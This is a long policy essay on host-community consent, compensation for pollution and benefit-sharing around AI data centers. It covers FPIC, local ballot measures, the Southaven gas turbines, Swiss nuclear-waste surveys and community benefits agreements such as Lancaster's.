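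Poverty can weaken consent without canceling it. Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, examines the claim that women in poor countries can't validly agree to carry children for foreign couples. He finds some merit in one version of the claim, but thinks a ban would be hard to justify because many other jobs that poor people take raise the same worry. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, says that agreement doesn't bind if one side got it through an unfair bargaining advantage. A county with one part-time lawyer, negotiating against a deadline set by a trillion-dollar company, may have that complaint even if its residents aren't poor.

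The better remedy is to make refusal easier. Sick people can decide more freely whether to join a drug study if researchers will give them the drug either way. Similarly, if a state repaired a town's school whether or not the town accepted a data center, residents could judge the data center by its own effects. Large payments for saying yes may make refusal harder if they lead people to overlook the risks.

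### When the smoke crosses a border

Suppose a data center owner wants to run gas turbines at the edge of a town with 10,000 voters. After full disclosure, the town votes 60 percent to 40 percent in favor. The wind usually carries the exhaust into the next state, where 15,000 adults live under it and have no vote. A pollster finds that 30 percent of them would have voted yes.

| Group | In favor | Against |
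|---|---|---|
| Town voters | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults downwind in the next state | 4,500 | 10,500 |
| Everyone together | 10,500 | 14,500 |

The project wins comfortably when only the town votes, but it would lose 42 to 58 if everyone who breathes the exhaust could vote. Even with that larger electorate, a majority's approval wouldn't mean that everyone affected had consented.

The 6,000 people who voted yes have consented, at least to the effects described to them, but the 4,000 who voted no have not. Their taking part in the vote can't be what gave the town permission, because the result would have bound them even if they had stayed at home. If anything binds them, it is the town's authority to make decisions for its residents. That authority plausibly covers traffic and land use, but it is much less plausible that it allows a majority to give up a neighbor's claim not to have their lungs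 damaged.

The town can't consent on behalf of people in the next state. Exhaust from the Southaven turbines, for example, drifts from Mississippi into Tennessee. The two states could have held a joint hearing and required approval from both. But nobody could have asked everyone affected, because the pollution also adds a tiny risk for millions of people farther away. If all of them had to agree, nobody could run a power plant or drive a truck. Because consent is unworkable for burdens spread so widely, people need legal limits on pollution and a claim to repair.

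### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than other host communities to be asked for their consent. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which sets a standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Article 32 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent before approving any project that affects their lands or resources, including water. Consent is free if nobody has pressured or manipulated them, prior if they can decide before officials approve the project, and informed if they know what it involves. Other articles are stricter and forbid governments to relocate Indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without consent.

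Lawyers disagree about whether Article 32 amounts to a veto, since a government could sincerely seek consent, fail to get it and go ahead. The Declaration is not a treaty. When the United States endorsed it in 2010, it said it understood FPIC to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement.

The standard applies to peoples because it rests on self-determination. Indigenous peoples governed themselves on their land before the present countries existed. Many never agreed to join those countries, and some have treaties with them. An American town, by contrast, gets its powers from its state, and its residents help elect the legislature that can overrule it. A tribe's consent is therefore more like one government's agreement with another than like a resident's vote on a rezoning. A town may still deserve a say because of the harm it would suffer, but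 that argument doesn't rest on self-determination.

A dispute over a proposed data center near the Yellowstone River shows how hard the standard can be to apply. Ironcloud (2026) reports in *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* that the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council voted to ban data centers, while the Apsáalooke (Crow) had not taken a position by late October. A council can ban construction on land it governs, but a project outside that land could affect the same river. FPIC would require the government to seek agreement from each people whose water was at risk. The Apsáalooke's lack of a position would not count as consent, and neither people could consent for the other.

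Tribes differ on whether to accept large data centers. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), a survey on a tribal law blog, lists some that have rejected them, some that have paused them for study, and others that welcome them. FPIC protects a tribe's decision to accept a data center as much as a decision to refuse one. It doesn't protect members who disagree with their council, so the problem of the outvoted minority arises here too.

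### Bans, pauses and opinion surveys

Outside tribal land, American voters have begun to demand a direct say over data centers. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states and supported restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities banned data centers outright, and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution to these concerns and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought over it for years.

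These results are strong evidence about the places that voted, but opponents had usually organized there already, so other towns might vote differently. In June 2026, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the first local data center ban enacted by voters. Voters can also ask for less than a ban. In April 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring their approval before the city offers tax incentives to a data center developer.

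National opinion was less settled in January 2026, when the Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults for *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*. Thirty percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby and 6 percent thought mostly good, but more people saw good than bad effects on local jobs and tax revenue. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers. People who had heard a lot were more negative. Sixty-seven percent of them said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. Learning more may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have followed the news more closely. Pew did not ask whether towns should have a veto. Seventy-one percent of Ohio residents supported a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

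A temporary ban, or moratorium, can help residents give informed consent by allowing them time to study a project. FAS tracked 42 local actions on data centers, 14 of which were moratoria. Officials usually explained that their zoning codes didn't mention data centers and that they needed time to write rules.

Statewide moratoria are harder to defend as a form of local consent, because they also stop towns that want a data center. Maine's legislature passed a temporary moratorium in 2026. Governor Janet Mills had sought an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town the state expected to benefit greatly. She vetoed the bill in April, and legislators failed to override her. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order imposing the first statewide moratorium on data center permits. Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations,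 Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, objects that the New York pause looks like accountability but lacks the structural change that would require it. Unless the state changes its rules before the pause ends, tribes and towns will then have no more power to refuse a data center than they had before.

Many residents can't force a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone that the county council had approved for data centers. The state's highest court blocked the referendum, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum and that the ballot question was also unclear.

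### Whether communities should have a veto

Giving every affected household a veto can stop projects that could leave everyone better off. Suppose a data center would bring its owner and users $60 million and cost 200 neighboring households $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. The owner could compensate every household in full, leaving a gain of $50 million. But if 199 households settle for $50,000, the last one can demand almost all of the remaining gain, because the project can't go ahead without its consent. Each household therefore has a reason to settle last, and the talks may fail. Economists call this the holdout problem.

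A majority vote among the neighbors keeps a single holdout from blocking a project, but a town's refusal can still hurt people elsewhere who would have used the project and had no vote. If every town could refuse every project, the country might struggle to build power lines, apartments and wind farms, as well as data centers.

Letting a larger electorate decide is unfair in another way, because people who will never hear a data center can outvote those who will. Imagine a county with 100,000 voters, of whom 1,000 live close enough to hear the data center. If 900 of these neighbors vote no and 60 percent of the other voters vote yes, the project wins by 59,500 votes to 40,500.

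Consent requirements should be stricter when the burden is more serious, as they tend to be in medicine. A project that would seriously endanger the health of particular households should need their individual agreement, or a design that removes the danger. An agreement in Festus, Missouri, is a small step toward this because it gives owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site the option to sell. But those owners can't refuse the project, and the option doesn't help tenants.

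Everyone close enough to notice the noise, traffic and changes to the landscape should get to vote on them, including people across a border. The state could overrule a refusal only after showing that the project meets strict limits on harm and has no reasonable site elsewhere. A data center can usually be built in many places, while a power line often has to cross one town or another, so a town that refuses a data center does less harm to everyone else. If every suitable town refused, the state could meet that test and choose a site. Officials might draw the voting area to get the result they want, so an independent body should draw it before anyone campaigns.

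A veto would be worth more to a rich suburb that can turn down tax revenue than to a poor county that needs it for schools, so giving every community a veto could steer data centers toward those least able to refuse. The available evidence doesn't clearly show this happening. TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers* summarizes an analysis in which the researcher Geoff Holtzman found the most resistance in neighborhoods with median incomes from $8,000 to $72,000, and the least in those from $133,000 to $250,000. Where working-class areas resisted, owners canceled or delayed almost a third of projects, compared with just over 5 percent in areas without notable opposition.

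Poorer communities clearly can refuse data centers, and often succeed. But comparisons with richer communities include only proposals that the public knows about. A company that expects a lawsuit from a wealthy suburb may never propose a data center there, so the suburb never has to protest. To find out whether richer places refuse more easily, researchers would need lists of the sites that companies considered and dropped, which companies rarely publish.

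## Compensation for harm

A data center owner can offer money to residents who never agreed to live with the center's noise or exhaust. The money is compensation if it returns them to where they would have been without the harm. Owners also pay residents for other reasons, and people often disagree about what a payment is for. Cass, Walker and Devine-Wright (2010), in *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes*, studied the money that renewable energy companies offer to communities in Britain and asked whether people see it as a bargaining tool, a right or a bribe. Walker, Russel and Kurz (2015), in *Community benefits or community bribes*, report that such payments have met with cynicism in many places.

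### Repair, price and bribe

Suppose a data center's owner gives a family $10,000. If exhaust from the site has made one of the family's children ill, the money is meant to repair the harm. It should match what the family lost, and the family can accept it and still think the owner did wrong. If the family agreed in advance to let cooling fans run at night, the money is a price. The family could have asked for more or refused, and it has no complaint about the fans as long as they are no louder than promised. If the owner pays the family to hide its air monitor readings from the regulator, the money is a bribe. The neighbors' safety also depends on those readings, so the family has no right to take money for hiding them.

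A settlement can compensate a family for harm and also buy their silence. The owner of a polluting facility might offer to pay a sick child's medical bills only if the parents never mention the illness in public. The parents already have a claim to that money, so the condition makes them give up something extra to get it, and other families aren't warned. Regulators could let the two sides keep the amount confidential but cancel any term that hides the harm.

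A whole community can also negotiate compensation, which a US National Academies publication on siting waste facilities calls "bartered consent." Supporters of this approach see two problems with how siting is usually done: the benefits go to people elsewhere, and the host community has no say in the decision. They would therefore offer residents both compensation and the means to bargain over it. A company that announces a payment and then builds regardless of residents' response addresses only the first problem.

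*Compensation or bribery* (Hannis and Rawles, 2013) examines how to tell compensation from a bribe when a community hosts radioactive waste. In a report published by the Swedish Government (2016), the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste drew five conditions from that chapter and tested a real agreement against them. In 2009 the municipalities of Oskarshamn and Östhammar were candidates to host Sweden's spent nuclear fuel. The waste company SKB and its owners promised to create 1.5 to 2 billion kronor of value there through projects such as roads, training and business development. In 2015 an antinuclear campaigner reported Östhammar to the police, accusing it of taking bribes, but the anti-corruption prosecutors found no crime.

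One of the conditions would forbid any offer meant to persuade the community. That is too strict, because every buyer tries to persuade a seller. Hannis and Rawles instead require good reasons for choosing the site even without the money, based on criteria that residents helped to debate. For a data center, those criteria might include spare grid capacity, a reliable water supply and distance from homes.

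Another condition rules out rewards for exposing other people to wrongful harm, which are the clearest mark of a bribe. A town near a state border can easily violate this condition by taking money to approve turbines whose exhaust drifts into the next state and mostly harms people there.

Hannis and Rawles also suggest that whoever makes the offer should be independent of the industry. The Swedish council disagrees in part, since people may think it natural for the industry that produced the waste to pay. It was more worried about the influence that money can buy. According to Swedish Radio, SKB was paying most of the salary of Östhammar's business development manager, and a law professor warned that residents might come to see the municipality as beholden to the company. The council suggests charging the industry a special fee and letting a publicly appointed group distribute the money.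 The same arrangement would suit data centers, because the polluter should pay for repair without deciding how much a neighbor's loss is worth.

The Swedish agreement also assigned 75 percent of the value to Oskarshamn, the municipality that SKB did not choose. The council thinks this makes the agreement look less like a bribe. A state could copy the idea by paying every town that agrees to study a data center proposal, whatever the town decides.

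The remaining two conditions concern whether money should be involved at all. Compensation should not turn a willingness to serve the public into a financial deal, and it should not put a price on things that people value partly by refusing to sell them. These worries are reasonable, but critics can take them too far when the community is poor. In *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Sachs opposed a tribe's plan to store nuclear waste but thought it was especially weak to object that the money would bribe a poor community. Sachs saw more merit in the complaints that the US government had targeted tribes and that the tribe's leaders had coerced its members.

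### Whether an owner must ask first or may pay afterwards

The law can protect a resident's claim to clean air or quiet in three ways, and the standard terms for them come from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the claim must first buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it without the holder's consent if they pay a value set by a court or agency, even if the holder would have demanded more. If the claim is inalienable, its holder can't sell it at all.

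The law may protect the same house differently depending on who wants it. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but a government can take the house for a road and pay what it considers the market value. Calabresi and Melamed describe four ways to apply property and liability rules to pollution. The table below shows how each would work for gas turbines at a data center.

| Rule | What happens at the site | Main difficulty |
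|---|---|---|
| Neighbors may forbid the pollution | The turbine owner has to buy their agreement | One neighbor can hold out for a huge sum |
| The owner may pollute but must pay | A court or agency sets the amount | Someone has to measure each loss |
| The owner may pollute freely | Neighbors can only pay the owner to stop | Each neighbor waits for the others to pay |
| Neighbors may stop the pollution but must pay the owner's costs | An agency divides the bill among them | The people harmed pay for the cleanup |

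Calabresi and Melamed defend the last rule with an imaginary factory that burns cheap coal, employs low-income workers and pollutes a wealthy district. If the rich homeowners pay for cleaner coal, they get better air and the workers keep their jobs. Southaven is nearly the reverse, because many people in the pollution hotspot are poor and the rule would make them buy pollution controls for one of the world's most valuable companies.

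A property rule gives residents the most power, but the owner of a large gas plant could never buy the agreement of everyone who breathes its exhaust. A liability rule removes the need for everyone's agreement, although it can underpay people who value something more than the market does. For example, an appraisal of Krystal Polk's home in Southaven would leave out its long history in the family.

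Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief can't simply pay for what he steals, as a liability rule would allow, because paying a set price doesn't show that he values the thing more than its owner does. A thief could also have made an offer first. The law lets a careful driver pay afterwards because he couldn't have bargained with the stranger he injures. Polluters fall between the two, because they know what they will do and often whom they will harm, but they usually can't negotiate with everyone affected.

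A property rule seems to suit effects that reach only a few households, such as fan noise, while a liability rule, along with legal limits, seems to suit exhaust that spreads over thousands of people. People must be able to collect the payment in practice. If a court demands proof that a particular turbine caused a particular death, nobody will win a case, and the owner will be able to pollute without paying, even if the law entitles victims to compensation.

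### Gains that could compensate the losers

Economists often approve of a project if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. They call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The test doesn't require the people who gain to pay anything.

Suppose the Southaven turbines earn their owner $300 million a year more than it would make by waiting for grid power. Qiang and colleagues estimate the health damage at $49 million a year, so the owner could pay for all of it and keep $251 million. The project would still pass the test if the owner paid nobody and kept the full $300 million, since the total gain would be the same, but the people harmed would go uncompensated.

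Defenders of the test reply that governments approve thousands of projects, and that someone who loses from one will gain from many others. Everyone may end up better off over time, without the expense of settling each claim. This is a good argument about small losses that fall on different people each time, such as delays from roadwork. It is much weaker if companies keep returning to the same places because the land is cheap and the power lines are already there. It fails for someone who dies, because they can't benefit from later projects.

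The test also measures losses in money, and Calabresi and Melamed point out that how much people will pay to avoid a loss depends partly on how much they have. A rich family might pay $5,000 a year for quiet nights while a poor family could afford only $500, even if both sleep equally badly. A planner who added up these sums would treat the rich family's sleep as ten times as important.

Requiring actual payment also tests whether the gains are real. Calabresi and Melamed observe that if a polluter can't stay in business when it has to pay for the damage, the pollution was not worth its cost. If a company never has to pay, it can claim almost any benefit for its project and nobody has to check the claim.

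### Who would receive money for the Southaven turbines

Qiang and colleagues used a computer model of how the exhaust spreads to estimate where the $49 million of damage falls. The table's averages per resident are each amount divided by the approximate population.

| Place | Share of damage | Damage per year | Average per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 18% | $9 million | $3 |
| Tennessee | 35% | $17 million | $2.40 |
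| Other states and Washington, DC | 47% | $23 million | 7 cents |

A fund for the host town would miss most of the people harmed. Even if everyone harmed in Mississippi lived in Southaven, the fund would reach people who bear only $9 million of the $49 million in damage. If the owner paid the full $49 million to the town, Southaven would receive more than five times its share and South Memphis would receive nothing.

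The division also depends on the model. An alternative model, which assumes that the turbines release their exhaust at ground level, puts about 97 percent of the deaths outside Mississippi. It also estimates more deaths, so the total damage would be about $68 million and Mississippi's share about $2 million. Under both models, most of the money should go outside the state, but an agency would have to choose one model before paying anyone.

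Spending some money close to the turbines still makes sense because the $49 million leaves out harms that are probably concentrated nearby, such as noise and childhood asthma. About 30,100 children live in the hotspot. A local fund could pay for asthma care and for making homes quieter. But most of the hotspot's residents live in Tennessee, so even a local fund would have to spend money across the state line.

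Paying only the official host can also set communities against each other. The village of Butte, Nebraska, supported a proposal to host low-level radioactive waste in return for a compensation package, while the surrounding county and neighboring communities strongly opposed it, according to Probe International's *Protecting Communities and Individuals When Siting a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility* (1996). The money may have increased the village's support, but its neighbors had much the same reasons for concern and no compensation to offset them.

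### When pollution controls should come before payment

Calabresi and Melamed would generally put the cost of pollution on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If it is clear who that is, the law can forbid the pollution, and nobody has to work out what each victim has lost. People in South Memphis can buy air filters for their bedrooms, but they can't clean the air outside. The owner of the turbines there can remove most of the nitrogen oxides with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which some of the turbines already have.

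Pollution controls should come before compensation when the pollution kills people or makes them seriously ill and the owner can prevent it for less than the value of the damage. New turbines meet this standard because selective catalytic reduction (SCR) prevents damage worth more than it costs over their working life. Regulators in Memphis already require SCR. Their 2025 permit for Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's earlier data center in the city, covers 15 turbines and sets the same limit on nitrogen oxides as the permit for the permanent plant in Southaven.

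Whether charging a turbine's owner for damage gives it enough reason to install selective catalytic reduction (SCR) depends on what the bill includes. SCR takes years to pay for itself, so an owner charged for only one year's damage at Southaven would save money by polluting and paying. The same would be true if Mississippi charged the owner for thirty years of damage but counted only harm to the state's residents. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose emission standards that still apply to a turbine when it moves to another site.

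Adding SCR to the turbines already running at Southaven is harder to justify. The damage avoided during their remaining time there is worth less than 8 percent of the cost, and a retrofit would cost more than $140 million per death prevented. The same money could almost certainly save more lives if spent on cleaner buses or medical care in the same neighborhoods. A regulator could reasonably order the owner to run its cleanest turbines first and pay for the remaining harm.

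But turbines often run for many years after they leave a temporary site. Qiang and colleagues calculate that retrofits pay for themselves after 12 to 14 years, within the 15 years of remaining life that the EPA assumes for modified or rebuilt turbines. A retrofit may therefore be a good investment for the country even if it is a poor one for Southaven's regulators. Installing SCR before a turbine first enters service takes about 20 percent less capital than adding it later.

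Pollution controls rarely remove all the harm. Even with SCR on every turbine at Southaven, about $6 million of damage a year would remain. The people who bear that damage would still have a claim to payment.

### What money can't repair

The EPA's figure of $11.3 million per death adds up what many people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $113 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.3 million to prevent one death on average. The figure helps a regulator decide how much to spend on safety, but it doesn't measure what a person's life is worth to them or their family. The family may receive money for lost income and care, but no payment from a company can compensate the person who died, who lost the most.

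The Southaven turbines kill about four people a year, but nobody can compensate their families because nobody knows which deaths the turbines caused. One answer is to pay people for their exposure to the pollution before anyone dies from it. At the EPA's value of a statistical life, someone whose yearly risk of death rises by 1 in 200,000 would receive $56.50. Nobody would have to prove what caused an illness, because an agency would need to know only where people live and how much pollution reaches them.

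The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act is a partial precedent. It pays fixed sums to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests and later developed certain cancers, and they don't have to prove that fallout caused their illness. A National Academies committee described three duties behind the program: to right a wrong, to restore a loss and to compensate for the loss's effects. A check for $56.50 may cover the expected cost of a small risk, but it doesn't right the wrong if the owner could easily have prevented the pollution. Recipients also haven't agreed to sell their health at that price, so paying them shouldn't excuse the owner from installing controls.

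Compensation based on property values can pay people different amounts for the same harm. Suppose noise from a data center lowers every house price on a street by 5 percent. The owner of a $400,000 house loses $20,000 and the owner of a $100,000 house loses $5,000, although both hear the same noise. A tenant receives nothing, and the landlord may be paid for noise that only the tenant hears. Property values are a suitable measure for a homeowner who has to sell at a lower price, but a poor measure of lost sleep or damaged health, which an agency should value equally for everyone. Payments based on exposure give the same amount to a renter and a homeowner who breathe the same air.

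Individual payments are impractical far from the site, where a person's share may be only a few cents a year, less than it would cost to send. The owner could instead pay the $23 million total of these small claims into pooled health funds that support clinics, air filters or cleaner school buses across the affected area. The rules could require each fund to pay for new services, so that state governments don't use the money to replace their own health spending.

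Critics can object that a pooled fund may help the wrong people. If a new clinic saves five lives in one city while exhaust kills four people in another, fewer people die overall, but nobody has compensated the four. The fund comes closer to compensation if it protects the same people who bear the risk. Filters in the homes and schools under a plume could reduce each resident's total exposure to about what it was before the turbines arrived. This would repair the harm, but only for people who live close enough to the turbines for the fund to identify them.

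### Why an offer of money can reduce support

People may become less willing to host an unwanted project when someone offers to pay them. In the best-known study, published in 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for radioactive waste. At first, 50.8 percent said they would accept the waste. When the researchers asked again, adding that the national parliament had decided to compensate all residents of the host community, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

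In a second survey, of 206 people, the offer of compensation cut acceptance from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. This drop of about a third was smaller than the drop of about half in the first survey. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the sums reached $8,700 per person but that the amount made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that money had displaced people's sense of civic duty, an effect economists call crowding out. Some residents may have been willing to do their share for the country but not for pay. Hannis and Rawles mention another possibility, that residents saw the offer as a bribe. The Swedish council uses an example from the social scientist Edmundo Claro to show that whether payment seems appropriate depends on the relationship. A son helping his father move house would find an offer of wages strange, while a moving company would expect payment.

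Later research supports the general idea but does not show that money always reduces support. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, reviewed laboratory studies and other evidence and concluded that payment can weaken people's own motivation under some conditions and strengthen it under others. Hannis and Rawles also cite studies in which people responded differently to public goods, such as schools and fire stations, than to cash. Butte, the Nebraska village, supported the waste site for which it stood to receive compensation.

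In the Swiss surveys, researchers put both questions to the same people and had no comparison group that heard the question twice without an offer of compensation. Some of the drop in support could have come from thinking about the waste a second time, but this is unlikely to explain all of it because support fell so far.

It is uncertain whether the effect would appear with data centers. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, so accepting it could feel like a service to the country. Few people feel a civic duty to host a private company's computers, so money would have less of that motive to displace. Residents may expect a business to pay and be offended if it doesn't. But those who learn of the project only after their council has signed a secrecy agreement may see any payment as a bribe. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning residents near a proposed site to be offered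 nothing, cash, or a clinic paid for by an independent fund.

The Swiss surveys also tested only offers of money made before a project, so they don't justify a company's refusal to repair harm afterwards. A villager who turns down money for accepting a waste store can still expect the operator to pay for the damage if it leaks.

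## Sharing the benefits with host communities

A data center owner that has compensated everyone it harmed may still make a large profit from the site, and some people think the host community should get part of it. Benefit-sharing is easy to confuse with compensation because both can be paid to the town, but compensation is owed only when the project harms someone. Paying for asthma care that a child needs because of the site's exhaust is compensation. A yearly share of the site's earnings would be benefit-sharing, owed even if the project harmed nobody, if the host community has any claim to it.

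How much a town gains from a payment depends on how much of it compensates for damage. Suppose a data center does $10 million of damage to its neighbors and the owner gives the town $15 million. The benefit is $5 million, even if the owner describes the whole sum as a gift, because the other $10 million only makes up for the neighbors' losses. The town must pass that money on to the neighbors who suffered the losses for it to do even that.

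### Why an owner might owe something for a harmless project

AI companies compete for the few places that can supply hundreds of megawatts soon. Residents helped make those places suitable, since their electricity bills paid for the power lines and their taxes paid for the roads. People who supply something scarce can usually expect payment for it. But ratepayers across the whole utility paid for the lines, so by this argument both they and the town where the lines meet have a claim to payment.

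A town might also claim a share of a gain that it and the owner make together. Suppose the town's site lets the owner open a year earlier than its next-best site would, which is worth $60 million, and the owner has already agreed to compensate everyone it harms. Neither can get the $60 million without the other, and an equal split would give each $30 million. Only this extra $60 million is in dispute. The owner might object that it is risking billions and the town nothing, but it would take much the same risk at its next-best site. If a neighboring town offers an equally good site, the owner no longer needs this town to gain the $60 million, so the town loses its claim to half of it.

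The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree and benefit. A tow-truck driver who charges $2,000 to rescue a motorist from a snowdrift leaves the motorist better off, but takes unfair advantage of the emergency. Wertheimer's standard for a fair price is roughly what informed buyers and sellers would agree to in a competitive market. By that standard, a company exploits a poor county if it pays $1 million for a site that would have cost $20 million in such a market.

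The same standard can also give a low price if dozens of counties have suitable sites, because competition would push the price toward the cost of hosting and leave little beyond compensation. Counties do compete for data centers, but often under secrecy agreements that hide the buyer's identity, so the bidding isn't the informed market Wertheimer had in mind. His account therefore supports open bidding and expert help for small counties more clearly than any particular sum.

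The main objection to benefit-sharing is that a data center's owner has already paid the landowner an agreed price and will pay taxes every year. A profitable supermarket owes its town nothing more, so it is hard to see why a data center should. This objection is persuasive if the owner pays ordinary taxes in full, because residents usually share in the success of local businesses through taxes. It is weaker where the land became valuable mainly because the public built power lines and rezoned it, since the seller keeps that increase in value. It fails where the government has waived the taxes, as American states and counties often do for data centers.

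### How a community benefits agreement works

In the United States, host communities usually negotiate their share through a community benefits agreement (CBA). Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* describes it as a binding contract in which a developer promises benefits and the community agrees to support the project or not to oppose it. Cities and residents' groups have signed such contracts for stadiums, housing and solar farms. A CBA covers one project, while a zoning ordinance applies to every data center in town.

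Who signs an agreement with the developer determines who can sue to enforce it. If a coalition of residents signs, it can sue the developer directly, but if only the city signs, a resident kept awake by the data center has to persuade the city to act. A council's signature also doesn't show that residents consented. *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, a guide from the Pennsylvania environmental groups Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture, uses the term "host community agreements" for contracts with a municipality because residents often have no part in negotiating them.

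A useful promise includes a number, a way to measure it, and a penalty that costs more than keeping the promise. A judge can do little with a pledge to make "good faith efforts" to hire local people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* instead recommends reserving a set share of construction hours for local workers, typically 30 to 50 percent. It also suggests that the developer pay for lawyers and engineers the community chooses, and that the parties renegotiate every five years. To secure payments, it recommends a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't, so a small town can collect from the bank without suing a much richer company.

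The US Supreme Court requires that what a city demands in return for a permit be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A city can therefore require a developer to pay for damage that the project's trucks will do to a road, but it takes a legal risk if it demands a share of the profits. Taxes and voluntary contracts with the developer are safer ways to share gains unrelated to harm.

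### The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania

In late 2025 the city of Lancaster made a community benefits agreement with the three companies that own the Lancaster AI Hub, a project of three buildings on two campuses. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, will be the first tenant. Most of the terms in the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) are meant to prevent harm rather than share the project's benefits. The clearest benefit-sharing term provides $20 million, half for a local foundation's economic development fund and half for a city fund for sustainability and clean energy.

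The owners pay in installments of $2.5 million, when each building gets its construction loan and again when it opens. A $20 million letter of credit or a guarantee from a large company secures the payments. Only the two buildings on the east campus trigger payments. The west campus, which has about half of the project's floor space, adds nothing to either fund. An owner that never finances its building owes nothing for it. Columbia Law School counts another $250,000 for planning, but the contract deducts that sum from the $20 million.

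A committee of six decides how to spend the foundation's money. Two members represent the owners, and the city's planning department, a local development company, the foundation and the mayor's office have one seat each. No seat is reserved for a resident. The owners can influence how the community spends its own share, although they can't outvote the other members.

The limits on harm vary in strength:

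| Subject | What the owners promised | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus | The required yearly report covers only clean energy |
| Noise | No louder at nearby homes than the quietest hour before construction | After a complaint, the city can demand a new test only once every two years |
| Electricity | All of it from clean sources | Owners can use certificates from anywhere in the country, or pay to fall short |
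| Backup generators | Selective catalytic reduction or another approved system | No figure for how much pollution the equipment must remove |
| Local hiring | A plan with percentage goals | Only "good faith efforts" to meet them |

The water limit is the clearest. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, the site's previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day. The noise limit has been criticized for not naming a decibel level, which is a little unfair because measurements before construction will set one, and using the quietest hour makes the limit strict. Still, a campus that just met the limit would make a quiet night noticeably noisier, because two equally loud sounds together are about 3 decibels louder than either alone.

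The promise of clean electricity does not guarantee clean power for all twenty years of the agreement. An owner meets its duty for the full term by showing, before opening, a ten-year contract for entirely clean power. An owner with a contract for only 80 percent can instead make a single payment of $2.5 million on the east campus or $5 million on the west. At 60 percent, the payment doubles. Once it has paid, the owner has no further duty to use clean power, and the payment does not grow if the shortfall continues.

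If an owner breaks another promise, it has 30 days to fix the problem, and sometimes 30 more. The city can then ask a court to order compliance, which the city believes could include shutting the site down. Anyone who buys the property takes on the same duties. But the contract bars third parties from enforcing it, so neighbors can't sue under it.

Lancaster negotiated late. In February 2025 its zoning officer had advised that existing rules allowed the data centers, and demolition began before the council had a contract. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) blames the city's lost leverage for several gaps in the agreement, including the lack of air monitors and a community board. In return, the city exempted the project from the data center zoning rules it was about to adopt. The west campus keeps that exemption only if its owner submits plans within two years. According to Columbia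 Law School, the residents' group Lancaster Stands Up reported receiving a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted.

### What other communities received and gave up

Most of the ten agreements that FAS compared go by other names, such as "development agreement." FAS describes all ten as signed but notes that parts of the St. Louis deal may still be under negotiation. Eight include payments or projected contributions and nine deal with taxes, but only six mention water and five mention noise.

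| Place | Promised payments | Local tax treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | No tax breaks from the city |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | Developer will seek no tax breaks |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | No tax on equipment for 5 years, 5% of it for the next 10, then 25% for 10 more |
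| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 25% of most taxes on equipment for at least 15 years |
| El Paso, Texas | None | 80% rebate from the city, with city and county incentives worth up to $550 million |

The size of a community fund can be misleading. In Cedar Rapids, the fund is $18 million, but the city forecasts that the project will generate up to $1 billion in property taxes and that it will return about $529 million of that to the company. The fund equals just over 3 percent of this rebate. If the company would have come anyway, the city has given up $529 million to receive $18 million. If the rebate persuaded the company to come, the city gains the fund and the remaining $471 million in taxes, up to $489 million in total, minus the cost of the infrastructure it has to build.

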